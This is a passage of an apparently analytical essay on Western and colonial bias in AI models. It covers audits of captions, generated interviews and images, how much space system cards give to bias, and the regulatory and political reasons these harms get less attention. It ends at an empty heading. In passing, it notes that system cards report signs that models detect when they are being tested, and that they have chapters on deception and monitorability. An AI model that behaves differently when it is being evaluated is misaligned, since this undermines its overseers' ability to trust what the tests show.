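An older study shows the value of a comparison group. In *Beyond Algorithmic Bias*, Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya (2021) put more than 40,000 faces through Google's search-by-image tool and found that it gave white men more varied and positive labels than women and non-white people. Without the labels for white men as a comparison, they could have shown only that some labels were poor.

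The results may not apply to chatbots. Midjourney's description tool writes text for use as prompts for new pictures, and some captions included stray prompt settings, such as an image's proportions. Vivid detail is useful in prompts, and Alenichev and colleagues call Midjourney "a very expressive model". A chatbot asked what a photograph shows might be more cautious, or might recognise a human zoo. The study shows that colonial wording was still present in a commercial model in 2024, even though most of its training data was probably modern. Researchers could easily test this by giving the same photographs to current chatbots, many of which accept images.

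### Who asks the questions

The evidence about text is more direct. In *InsideOut*, Wan, Chen and Chang (2025) had five language models write interviews in which a reporter talks to local people in ten countries. The 4,000 prompts varied the interviewee's name, age, gender and occupation. A sixth model, chosen because it agreed well with two human experts on a sample, then judged whether the reporter came across as an insider or an outsider. The table gives the share of interviews with an outsider's tone for six of the ten countries.

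| Country | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5 7B | DeepSeek 7B | Average of all five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7% | 9% | 21% | 11% |
| India | 51% | 19% | 48% | 36% |
| China | 42% | 45% | 52% | 47% |
| Russia | 62% | 46% | 58% | 53% |
| Zambia | 60% | 68% | 64% | 61% |
| Papua New Guinea | 73% | 87% | 79% | 83% |

The reporters tended to ask Americans for their own thoughts, as if reporter and interviewee both already knew the country. They asked Chinese and Pakistani interviewees mainly about tradition and its conflict with modern life. This is close to what hooks means by standpoint, because a reporter can ask a respectful question and still treat the interviewee as a specimen of a culture.

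Qwen and DeepSeek come from Chinese companies, yet both wrote about China as outsiders far more often than they did about the United States. A model's training text therefore seems to matter more here than its owners' nationality, which counts against the part of the silicon gaze idea that concerns owners. Colonial history doesn't explain the order of the countries well either. Russia was never a Western colony, but the models treated it as more foreign than India, which was. Familiarity fits better, since Indians have written a lot about India in English.

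The United States is also the only rich Western country among the ten, so the results can't show whether the models default to the perspective of the West, the English-speaking world or just America. Four of the five models are small, and all date from 2023 or 2024. The default was also fairly easy to shift. When the models criticised and rewrote their own interviews, the gap between the United States and the other countries shrank by 61% on average.

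### The same clothes for every activity

Image generators provide a different kind of evidence. *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) defines exoticism as exaggerating some features of a culture, often at the expense of accuracy. Unlike an ordinary stereotype, exoticism persists even when the prompt makes it out of place. In the paper's generated images, Egyptians wear the striped headcloths of the pharaohs while cooking or sitting on a plane. These headcloths went out of fashion about two thousand years ago, so no statistic about modern Egypt could justify showing them.

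To measure this persistence, the team had Stable Diffusion XL draw "a person from Egypt" and then the same person hiking, cooking, working and so on. A program called CLIP turned each picture into a list of numbers. The similarity of two lists *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and |a| and |b| are the lists' lengths as vectors. In this study, scores run from 0 to 1, and a high score means that adding the activity hardly changed the picture.

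The average score was 0.74 for 13 countries in the Global South and 0.40 for the United States, Britain and Australia. Colombia had the lowest average of the Southern countries at 0.63, still well above the highest Northern average of 0.42. Papua New Guinea scored 0.88 because the model drew shirtless people in face paint whatever they were doing.

The gap is large, but the choice of countries probably inflates it. Ghosh and colleagues selected Southern countries where earlier research had found strong bias, and Northern ones that image generators were known to depict well. Norway, Scotland and Japan might have scored higher than Britain as a whole. The measure also covers the entire picture, so an unchanging background would raise the score as much as an unchanging headcloth. The team checked the pictures by eye and found the clothing differences they expected. However, they report the number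 of pictures per prompt inconsistently, as 25 in the main text and two in an appendix.

There may be a simple technical explanation. If the generator already draws Americans when a prompt says "person", then "from the USA" adds almost nothing and the activity determines the picture. "From Papua New Guinea" is a much stronger cue and could outweigh the cooking. But this is also a reasonable account of how a gaze might work in a machine, because the picture would show the American mainly as someone cooking and the Papua New Guinean mainly as a Papua New Guinean.

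The same thing happened within countries. When the prompt asked for Indigenous Americans in caps, the generator still gave them feathers, and it drew an Indigenous parliament around a fire. It drew a Brahmin professor teaching in a classroom but a Dalit professor teaching outdoors, with the students on the ground. These examples rest on the researchers' reading of selected pictures. The Indian-built generator Kalaido.ai drew Indians in ordinary clothes that suited the activity, although the paper shows only six of its pictures.

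### What "gaze" adds to "bias"

"Bias" usually suggests a measurement that is off by some amount. A researcher looking for bias in the human zoo captions would record the wrong people, ages, clothes and relationships as unrelated errors. The idea of a gaze links these errors, because they are the ones that someone who believed the exhibition's advertising would make.

The idea of a gaze also makes clear whose view the model repeats. Ludwig Heck, the director of Berlin Zoo, took part in kidnapping people for his exhibitions and later joined the Nazi party. Midjourney labelled him an "explorer" in one photograph. In a table of errors, this would appear as one wrong occupation among many, with no sign that it flatters the man in charge.

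The idea of a gaze also leads to a prediction that the idea of bias alone does not. If a model has a built-in gaze, the people in its outputs who investigate, explain and ask questions should tend to be Western, and the people they examine or help should not. The GPT-4 story about the American cardiologist and the nameless Guatemalan girl fits this prediction. So does one of Midjourney's captions for the Dahomey village in Chicago, which mentions an early photographer "documenting tribal culture".

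A standpoint could also plausibly get into a model without anyone intending it. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) audits a program that dataset builders use to score how attractive images are and decide which to keep. The audit concludes that the program's scores for art reflect white, Western tastes. The program was also more likely to give high scores to images with captions mentioning women than to those with captions mentioning men. A model trained on the remaining images would learn from a collection already filtered by some people's tastes.

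However, if one standpoint produced all the errors in the human zoo captions, which are the theory's main dataset, those errors should tend to occur together. Judging by the published counts, they don't seem to. If the five codes had occurred independently, about 18% of the captions would have had three or more, assuming each code was counted at most once per caption, but only 10% did. This doesn't refute the idea, because captions are short and some codes partly exclude each other.

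### Objections to the concept

A language model doesn't have one viewpoint, since it can summarise Lord Cromer's opinion of Egyptians in one answer and Walter Rodney's opinion of colonial administrators like Cromer in the next. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT models' default answers were closest to the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, and that naming another culture in the prompt could shift those answers. Most users don't name a culture, so the default still matters. Defaults also vary with the task, so a claim about a model's gaze should specify the task. Trhlik and colleagues, for example, found that models ranked Southern countries more favourably for a video blog than when the prompt gave no purpose.

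A more serious problem is that the concept can fit almost any result. The human zoo study classes a caption as essentialist if it calls clothing "traditional", but as cultural erasure if it calls the clothing a T-shirt or rags. It also treats descriptions of cheerful people as infantilising and descriptions of hungry people as portraying a "Suffering Other". A caption could pass by correctly identifying the people and what the exhibitors were doing to them, but few people could write that caption from the photograph alone. The five biases that Kerche and colleagues propose have a similar problem, because together they can explain both high and low rankings.

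Fanon offers a reply when he recalls that people who liked him said they did so in spite of his colour, while people who disliked him insisted that his colour had nothing to do with it. Both groups brought up his colour, and he is right that opposite remarks can express the same attitude. Counting only insults would miss this. But a researcher who uses the idea to explain data needs to say in advance which remarks would not express that attitude.

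"Western" is also too coarse a label. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) compared models' answers with local and American values, and found that five of six models leaned towards American values in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese. The Netherlands, Denmark and Portugal were all colonial powers, so a model that defaults to American values isn't simply repeating the colonisers' view. This resembles hooks's complaint that "women" in film theory meant white women. The obvious remedy is a narrower term, such as "American default", but anyone who calls that default colonial then has to show that it matches what colonisers wrote.

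### What would count against a gaze

Several results would make the concept much less useful:

- Midjourney infantilises the Germans in the mock village in Chicago about as often as the people from Dahomey.
- Models write about Estonia as outsiders as often as they do about a formerly colonised country with the same amount of text, whoever wrote that text.
- Image generators put Scots in kilts on planes and in kitchens as persistently as they put Egyptians in headcloths.

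Any of these would suggest that the models are repeating staged scenes or exaggerating whatever is unfamiliar. Those would still be faults, and might harm Zambians more than Estonians, but explaining them would not require a colonial standpoint.

Another test would reverse the roles. A researcher could ask a model to write as a reporter from Lusaka who visits a small town in Ohio for Zambian readers. Such a reporter might find it odd that so many people eat lunch alone in their cars and ask a resident to explain the custom. If the model made Ohio seem as strange to this reporter as it makes Zambia seem to American ones, the standpoint would depend on the prompt rather than being built into the model. If the Zambian reporter instead kept explaining Zambia to the Americans, the case for a built-in gaze would be much stronger.

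## What AI companies' published evaluations test

AI companies test a model before release and publish many of the results in a system card, which can be more than 200 pages long. Much of the card covers whether the model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and whether it obeys its developer's restrictions. Social bias gets less space, and the usual tests for it cover little of what audits find in the stories models write, the rankings they produce and the information they leave out.

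### OpenAI's cards from GPT-4 to GPT-6

OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, from March 2023, had a section on "harms of representation, allocation, and quality of service". OpenAI acknowledged that the model could reproduce stereotypes and demeaning associations, and warned that training a model to refuse can make bias worse in some contexts. This description is close to the one Barocas and his co-authors gave in 2017, but OpenAI did not score the problem.

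Later cards did give scores. The GPT-5 card (August 2025) used BBQ, a set of questions that can lead a model to guess from a stereotype. The bias section of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card uses another test, First-Person Fairness, which is the only test in the bias section of the GPT-5.6 card.

OpenAI's 2024 study *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* tested whether ChatGPT gives different answers to users with different names. In one example, a user asks for five simple projects for "ECE". An older model suggested early childhood education projects to Jessica and electrical engineering projects to William. Another language model compared many such pairs of answers and judged whether the differences reflected a harmful stereotype. It found that they did in about 0.1% of cases overall, and in around 1% for older models on some kinds of task.

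This method has an advantage over BBQ because it uses the kinds of requests people make. But it tests how a model treats the user, and most of the harms in audits of nationality affect other people. If Jessica and William both ask for a story about a doctor abroad and both get a helpless Guatemalan patient, the test records no difference. The original study also covered only English, two genders and four racial groups from American statistics, so it was not designed to cover Zambian or Kurdish users.

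The bias section of the GPT-5.6 card takes up less than a page, since it and the next chapter, on severe risks, both start on page 32. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two months later, has no heading on bias in the nine chapters before the one on severe risks. Page counts in the table run from the start of each chapter to the start of the next and exclude the three introductory chapters.

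| Chapter of the GPT-6 Astra card | Pages |
|---|---|
| Model safety (disallowed content, protections for minors, images) | 6 |
| Robustness to users and websites that try to manipulate the model | 4 |
| Health | 2 |
| Factual errors | 1 |
| Alignment (whether the model obeys restrictions and avoids deceiving people) | 23 |
| Monitorability (whether people can catch misbehaviour by reading its reasoning) | 28 |

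Alignment and monitorability fill 51 of the 64 pages before the chapter on severe risks, according to OpenAI's page numbers. Page counts are a crude measure of effort, because a company can report a routine test in a paragraph but may need pages to explain a new kind of deception. OpenAI may also have published a bias result elsewhere, or run a bias test without publishing the result.

The opening summaries are a better guide to what OpenAI considers important. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) begins with six main points about safety, and the GPT-6 Astra card begins with seven. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, also has seven. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz goes through them in his review, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), and they include cyber skills, AI self-improvement and signs that the model detects when it is being tested. None of the 20 points in the three cards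 concerns social bias. The GPT-6.2 card also moves the assessment of severe risks towards the front.

OpenAI tests for everyday harms as well as catastrophes. The GPT-6 Astra card reports on six categories of protection for teenagers, such as eating disorders and emotional reliance, and on long simulated conversations about self-harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both from October, list a separate benchmark for mental health. These harms mostly happen to the user, who can complain, stop paying or sue, whereas a Haitian whom a model describes to somebody in Ohio has much less recourse.

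### What a good BBQ score shows

Researchers at New York University built BBQ, a set of 58,492 questions, from stereotypes that people in the United States would recognise, with a published source for each stereotype. Each scene has an ambiguous and a clarified version, and each version has two questions, such as who forged the cheque and who acted honestly, so that a model can't do well by always naming the same person.

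The clarified questions have their own score:

bias = 2 × (stereotyped answers / all answers except "unknown") − 1

Suppose a model answers 100 clarified questions, 50 in which the facts fit the stereotype and 50 in which they contradict it. The model gets the first 50 right, but in the second 50 it gives 40 right answers and 10 stereotyped ones. In total, 60 of its 100 answers match the stereotype, so its bias score is 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, although 90% of its answers are correct. A model that answers every question correctly scores 0.

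Developers need to publish results for both the ambiguous and the clarified questions, because a model that answers "unknown" to everything gets 100% on the former and 0% on the latter. Even if a bank clerk told this model that the Frenchman forged the cheque, it would still answer "unknown" when asked who did it.

Only 3,080 of the questions, or 5.3%, are in the nationality category, so a model could get all of them wrong and still score 94.7% overall. A near-perfect overall score leaves little room for this problem. Le Jeune and colleagues report 99.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, so even if all its mistakes were about nationality, it got at most about 6% of those questions wrong.

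A near-perfect score on BBQ shows that the model very rarely accuses a member of a stereotyped group without evidence, at least in this format. That is useful in a program that reads insurance claims or police reports. But the score doesn't show that the model has no stereotypes. The questions have been public for years, so models may have seen them in training. BBQ also doesn't test how a model invents characters or chooses what to mention about a country, and the same Claude model produced stereotypes when it wrote stories.

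Researchers have adapted BBQ to other countries. KoBBQ, the Korean version, sorts the American questions into those that work in Korea, those that need a different target group and those to discard, and adds new ones on topics such as regional origin. The Chinese CBBQ covers household registration, which separates rural from urban citizens, and BharatBBQ covers caste in eight languages used in India. A developer could therefore build on BharatBBQ to test for caste bias, but the bias scores in OpenAI's and Anthropic's cards have come from the American original.

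### Hateful content and ordinary conversations

OpenAI's cards also report how often a model produces hateful content. This measure overlaps with representational harm, since slurs demean people, but it covers only the most blatant cases, and no such test would flag the story about Chanda and the smiling children.

The tests can also count harmless answers as failures. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on hate, where higher is better, compared with 0.943 for the preceding entry in the table. The company investigated and found that the low score came from requests to translate hateful text, which its rules allow. A grader that does not distinguish translating hateful text from expressing hate would also penalise a faithful summary of Lord Cromer's views on Egyptians.

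The GPT-5.6 card describes a method that could be much more useful for measuring representational harms. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the last answer from each and had the new model write a replacement. An automatic labeller then checked the replacements against the company's rules. OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 answers would break its policy on harassment. The method was sensitive enough to detect a rise in disallowed sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers.

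The same method could measure how often stereotypes appear in ordinary use, a figure that is still missing. If 1 in 200 answers were a story in which one character helps another and both nationalities are clear, a sample of 100,000 answers would contain about 500 such stories. That is enough to estimate how often the helper is a Westerner to within about four percentage points. The requests would come from real users, so a researcher's wording could not explain a lopsided result, as it could in an audit.

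The labeller would have to record who helps whom instead of looking for a forbidden sentence. This is arguably easier than judging harassment. The sample would still be incomplete because OpenAI used only text conversations from people who let the company use their data to improve its models.

### Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek

Anthropic, which develops Claude, groups bias with other tests of ordinary misuse. Its card for Claude Sonnet 5 states, in a chapter on safeguards and harmlessness, that the model performs about as well as its predecessors on "user wellbeing, or bias and integrity". This result is reassuring only if the earlier models did well on a test that measures the right thing. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a chapter with the same name in the card for the newer Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, after the chapters on severe risks and cyberattacks.

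Anthropic has tested for political bias in more detail. In 2025 it published a test that used 1,350 pairs of prompts asking for the same help from opposing political positions, such as essays for and against a policy, and compared the quality of the answers. OpenAI ran a similar evaluation at about the same time, using 500 prompts to measure whether GPT-5 stayed objective, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias*. Both companies focused on US politics.

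The paired method would be easy to apply to countries. A tester could ask for a profile of a Malawian poet and a Swiss one, then check whether only the first mentions poverty. Judging whether two political essays are equally helpful is subjective too, so it is harder to argue that portrayal is too subjective to test.

Google's model cards have been shorter. The November 2025 card for Gemini 3 Pro reported automated checks of text safety, safety in several languages, tone and unjustified refusals. It gave most results as changes from the previous model, so readers could see whether Gemini had improved but not how often it failed. The check on unjustified refusals is relevant, but one overall figure can't show whether a model declines to describe Somalis more often than Italians.

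The Chinese developer DeepSeek published safety results for its R1 model with a 2025 article in *Nature*. The results included scores on six public benchmarks, one of which was BBQ, and a comparison of the model's safety in 50 languages. At least one Chinese developer has therefore tested a model for stereotyping, although BBQ is based on American stereotypes.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), the broadest survey across developers, examined 186 reports that developers issued when releasing models and 183 later evaluations, mostly by outsiders. It found that developers' reporting on social impacts was sparse and often superficial, and that their reporting on bias had declined over time. Outside researchers covered bias more widely and more rigorously. OpenAI's shift from a section on representation in the GPT-4 card to a page or less in newer cards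 fits the decline in developers' reporting. However, the GPT-4 section contained no measurements, so the newer cards are not worse in every respect.

This division of labour works for questions that outsiders can test, such as what stories a model writes about Haiti, since anyone with an account can ask for them. It doesn't work for comparing the model before and after post-training, or for checking what it writes for millions of users, because only the developer can do either.

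### What governments ask for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, explains how companies can comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most powerful models must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The first draft also listed large-scale discrimination. The final text requires developers to look for other serious risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Discrimination can still qualify as one of these, but the developer makes the first judgment about whether it does.

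The Act also defines these "systemic" risks partly by their impact on the EU market. Google's advice about being alone with an Algerian could plausibly count, because many Algerians live in France, but an effect limited to how Canadians see Zambians probably would not.

China's rules are more specific. A 2024 technical standard requires developers to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including discrimination by ethnicity, nationality and region. At least 90% of a sample of answers must be acceptable. The model may refuse no more than 5% of a separate set of harmless questions, some of them about culture and customs. The refusal limit makes sense because a model could otherwise pass the first test by refusing to discuss ethnic groups. However, the standard also enforces political censorship, and a limit on discriminatory answers would do little to prevent rescue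 plots or missing theories.

A US presidential order of July 2025 required federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It cited an image generator that had changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings. The order gives suppliers a commercial reason to test for political slant and for this kind of misrepresentation, but no similar reason to check how their models portray people from the Global South, such as Guatemalans.

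The *International AI Safety Report* has also dropped its section on bias. The first edition, which about 100 experts wrote for governments in January 2025, had one. The second, in February 2026, narrowed its scope to emerging risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. A narrower report can cover each subject in more depth, and leaving out bias doesn't mean the experts think the problem is solved.

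Singapore's government has gone furthest in testing models on regional stereotypes. In its exercise, participants from nine Asian countries tried to provoke biased answers with prompts in English and their own languages. One of the four models tested was Claude, which is made by a leading American developer. The exercise was public and covered models already in use, and was not a condition for releasing them.

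### Developers' own work on the Global South

Company researchers have produced some of the best evidence on this subject. Google staff led the work on SeeGULL, the collection of stereotypes from many countries, and SPICE, the collection from India. Qadri and colleagues were also at Google when they tested its models for cultural erasure. Google's Amplify Initiative worked with 155 experts in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria and Uganda to write 8,091 difficult prompts in seven languages. Some of these countries barely appear in other test sets.

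OpenAI has mostly measured how well its models serve people in poorer countries. For the GPT-4o system card in 2024, it worked with outside researchers to translate tests into Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba. On school science questions in Hausa, accuracy rose from 6.1% with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 71.4% with GPT-4o, against about 95% for GPT-4o in English. These tests don't measure how the models portray Nigerians, since a model can answer science questions correctly in Hausa and still make every Nigerian businessman in its stories a fraudster. But the gain in accuracy may matter more to a Hausa speaker than any change in that portrayal.

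IndQA, which OpenAI released in November 2025, comes closer to testing whether a model knows a culture as its members do. OpenAI had 261 Indian experts write 2,278 questions in 12 languages, on subjects such as literature, food and religion, and the criteria for grading answers. GPT-5 scored about 35%. The score is low partly because OpenAI kept only questions that its best models at the time had failed. IndQA can therefore show progress from one model to the next, but it doesn't measure how often GPT-5 gets ordinary questions about India wrong.

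HealthBench, which appears in the GPT-6 Astra card, also draws on work outside rich countries. The 262 doctors who helped create it had practised in 60 countries. OpenAI reports a score of 58.3 for Astra. It now recommends a newer version of the benchmark aimed at clinicians, because the original is close to the point where differences between top models are mostly noise. The score is a single average, so it can't show whether advice for a patient in rural Malawi is as good as advice for one in Boston.

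Anthropic's *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023) compared a Claude model's answers to 2,556 international survey questions with those of people in each country. By default, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Telling it to answer as someone from another country brought its answers closer to that country's, but they sometimes reflected stereotypes. Translating the questions did not reliably make its answers more similar. The study measured whose opinions the model tends to give, not how it describes people who hold other opinions.

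### Which results can change a release

OpenAI has formal thresholds for capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and self-improvement. When it determined that GPT-6 Astra might reach the highest threshold for cyberattacks, it encrypted the model's files, monitored its use inside the company and paused work that didn't meet the new rules. Anthropic's results on dangerous skills affect who can use a model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, but everyone can use Fable because it has extra safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Only approved organisations can use Mythos.

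None of OpenAI's three thresholds covers portrayal. IndQA, SeeGULL and the survey of global opinions began as research projects, and their publications set no minimum score for releasing a model. Developers may well use them informally to decide what to improve, as they do with many benchmarks.

OpenAI checks models for hateful content before release and says they must meet a "safety bar", so it could in principle hold back a model that often insulted Nigerians. But the check grades one answer at a time, so it would miss a pattern across answers, such as a model politely portraying nearly every Nigerian as a patient.

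## Why these harms get less attention, and whether they should

Leading AI developers have set thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons, but rarely for how their models treat social groups. AI research has a similar imbalance. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers that ten leading AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Papers on AI safety grew from about 35 a year (0.5% of the total) to about 1,290 (6.4%). Only 254 papers in all six years focused on race. These made up about 1 in 12 papers at the three ethics conferences and about 1 in 600 at the seven larger ones.

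Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, partly because of how Silva and Oduro classified papers. They gave each paper one label, defining ethics as research on harms such as discrimination and safety as research on risks such as misuse and loss of control. A paper about racist output would therefore normally count as ethics. Only three of the 254 papers on race described racial harm in safety terms, which is more telling. The study is about anti-Black racism, so it is only indirect evidence about Dalits or Kurds.

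There are at least six possible explanations for the gap, and each is partly conjecture.

| Explanation | Documented | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Developers rank risks by severity | Most safety frameworks cover only a few severe risks | Developers weighed portrayals and ranked them lower |
| Portrayals have no agreed threshold | Most frameworks have no trigger for discrimination | The difficulty of agreeing on one is the reason |
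| Pressure comes from rich countries | Developers fix outputs that cause scandals | Complaints from poorer countries count for less |
| Few evaluators come from the affected populations | Workers in the Global South follow instructions that developers write | Different staff would choose different tests |
| Bias tests look solved | Top models score almost 100% on BBQ | High scores led companies to stop looking |
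| US politics made bias work costly | Subpoenas, a federal order and new contract terms | A company dropped tests of portrayal as a result |

### Severity and thresholds

Many developers publish a frontier safety framework, which sets out the dangers they will test for and what they will do if a model becomes capable of causing them. Most frameworks cover weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and a minority add risks such as unlawful discrimination at scale. Google DeepMind limits its framework to "possible severe risks stemming from high-impact capabilities".

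One reason to put severe risks first is that some are irreversible. A company can correct a demeaning portrayal in its next model but can't recall a pathogen. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, said in 2023 that after human extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter".

However, a developer can name severity as its criterion without ranking risks by it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Google DeepMind's framework only 10% for prioritising severe and probable risks, because the company had not explained in detail why it chose those risks over others. The frameworks are therefore good evidence of what developers say they care about, but they don't show that anyone compared portrayals with cyberattacks and found the portrayals less harmful.

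Frameworks also rely on if-then rules, which require a company to add safeguards or withhold a model if it can do a certain dangerous thing. A similar rule for portrayals would need a threshold, and nobody has agreed on how often a model may portray Americans as the rescuers before a company should act. But developers set thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks even though, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, their definitions of risk tiers and thresholds vary.

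Two companies have gone further on discrimination. The chipmaker Nvidia requires an ethics committee to review cases of "unlawful discrimination at scale", and Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, has a rule that covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use. Neither rule clearly applies to a story about a nameless Guatemalan girl. But a developer could write a similar rule that does apply to stories, such as one requiring an investigation if Canadians are the helpers in more than 60% of 1,000 stories about a Ghanaian and a Canadian pupil. The margin of error would be about three percentage points, so an unbiased model would almost never trigger the rule. The 60% threshold is arbitrary, but crossing it would only start an inquiry.

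### What post-training treats as safe

*Autocompleting inequality* (Zajko, 2025) examines the instructions and reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta published about post-training, mostly from 2022 and 2023. Zajko found that the companies used "safety" for a wide range of problems, including bomb-making instructions, erotic content, medical advice and stereotypes. In his view, their common feature is that they could damage the company. Microsoft had to withdraw its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users got it to produce racist messages, so a developer has a strong commercial reason to train its models not to produce such messages.

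OpenAI's 16 pages of instructions told the workers who trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to mark down answers that denigrated certain groups. The labelling form limited these groups to ten "protected classes", such as race, sex, age and disability. Zajko concludes that social divisions specific to the Global South "receive little or no attention", but acknowledges that companies probably test for more than they publish. Anthropic's instructions, however, suggested that workers ask the model about people from different cultures and check for stereotypes.

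Zajko's best evidence that companies respond to scandal comes from image generators. In 2024, Google's Gemini drew multiracial Nazis because Google had tuned it for diversity, and the company stopped it from drawing people for about half the year. OpenAI had announced a similar adjustment to DALL-E 3 in 2023, with sample portraits of veterinarians that became more varied in age and race. When Zajko requested the same portrait 40 times in August 2024, the veterinarians looked as uniformly white as they had before the adjustment. He suspects that OpenAI weakened the adjustment to avoid a scandal like Google's, but he can't confirm it. Whatever the reason, an improvement that a company reports at release may not last.

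Zajko claims that the true purpose of post-training is to make models safe to sell, but his sources don't fully support this. Training documents record what a company told its workers to do, and only sometimes why. Workers who judge one answer at a time can't see lopsided proportions across many answers, and this simpler mechanism would produce much the same result even without a commercial motive.

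### Who complains and who writes the tests

If scandals drive corrections, it matters where they happen. Google changed its answers about Algerians within days of complaints in France. In 2021 a South Korean company shut down its chatbot Lee Luda after a scandal at home. Complaints from Zambia may well carry less weight because it is a small market, but no study has compared how companies respond to similar complaints from rich and poor countries.

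India complicates this explanation. It is much poorer than France, but it is one of ChatGPT's largest markets, and OpenAI created IndQA for it. Yet GPT-5 chose caste stereotypes in Christopher's test. India's market size seems to have led to better service sooner than to better portrayals of Indians.

People in the Global South already do a lot of the evaluating, but they follow rules set by others, so the explanation about staff needs rewording. Zajko cites a study of one outsourcing firm where managers encouraged workers to think about "what the client might want". A Kenyan worker who finds a rescue plot insulting may have no way to record that on the evaluation form.

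Hiring people from the affected populations to write the rules may not be enough. Local knowledge helps, as the SPICE survey in India showed, but Singapore's Sea-Lion and Abu Dhabi's Falcon3-7B both did badly in tests of how they portrayed their own regions. It is plausible that these harms get less attention because few people from the affected populations choose the tests at the largest companies, but this is unproven without figures on the backgrounds of those who do.

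Speaking up inside a company can also be risky. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left the company after co-writing a paper that criticised large language models. She says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned. Zajko presents the case as an example of what happens when concerns about inequality threaten profits, but it is a single, disputed case.

### When a test stops finding anything

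High scores may explain why a company dropped the bias benchmark BBQ, but not why it didn't replace BBQ with a harder test. A company has little to report from a test that every new model passes, and OpenAI's bias sections did shrink as BBQ scores approached 100%, though no developer has given this as the reason. By contrast, when scores on OpenAI's health benchmark, HealthBench, neared their limit, OpenAI recommended a newer version.

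Academic research may not make up for this lack of attention. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025), a review of ten years of research, found narrow, gender-centred ideas of bias and a gap between academia and industry. Post-training can also make a model look less biased than it is. Zajko cites Hofmann and colleagues (2024), who found that models such as GPT-4 avoided open racism about African Americans but still judged people who wrote in African American English more harshly.

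### US politics since 2025

In March 2025, a US House committee subpoenaed 15 technology companies, including Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, about their past efforts to "advance equity" in AI, according to AP. The standards branch of the Commerce Department also removed AI fairness from its appeal to outside researchers and told them to focus on "ideological bias". The Star's *Tech industry tried reducing AI's pervasive bias* (2025), a version of the same AP story, mentions the concerns of Monk, an expert Google had once approached for help making its products more inclusive.

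President Trump's order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), followed in July. In it he rejected "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), which he defined to include "unconscious bias", "systemic racism" and the manipulation of racial or sexual representation in a model's output. The order covers only federal purchases, but if an agency ends a contract because the supplier broke these rules, the supplier must pay to remove the model. A company that made its model portray Kenyans as doctors more often in stories might worry that this counts as manipulation, although the order mentions race and sex, not nationality.

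The later rules redirected bias testing more than they discouraged it. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the White House budget office (OMB) allowed agencies to ask suppliers for the results of bias tests, such as tests using pairs of prompts on political topics, and said that comparisons across languages would sometimes be necessary. Hickok (2026) criticised the memo for letting suppliers evaluate themselves.

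Companies complained about the vague wording of a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for many federal agencies (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). By October the agency had removed most references to "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The Pentagon kept the phrase in its own guidance that month and told buyers that they had to comply with the White House directives (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

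There is some evidence that companies responded. OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in autumn 2025. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) linked OpenAI's results to the order, and Fortune (2025) described "unusually strong political pressure" around Anthropic's. But according to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), the company had reported on political bias with every model since February 2025, five months before the order. Anthropic may have anticipated the pressure or wanted the test anyway.

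The evidence that the order changed the models themselves is very weak. *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026) mentions changes in GPT-5's political forthrightness and Claude 4's expressions of compassion but calls this evidence anecdotal, and Anthropic released Claude 4 two months before the order. Reuel and colleagues had found by 2025 that developers' reporting on bias was already declining, so politics can't be the only cause. There is no documented case of a company dropping a test of how its models portray the Global South because of the order.

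### The case for putting portrayals second

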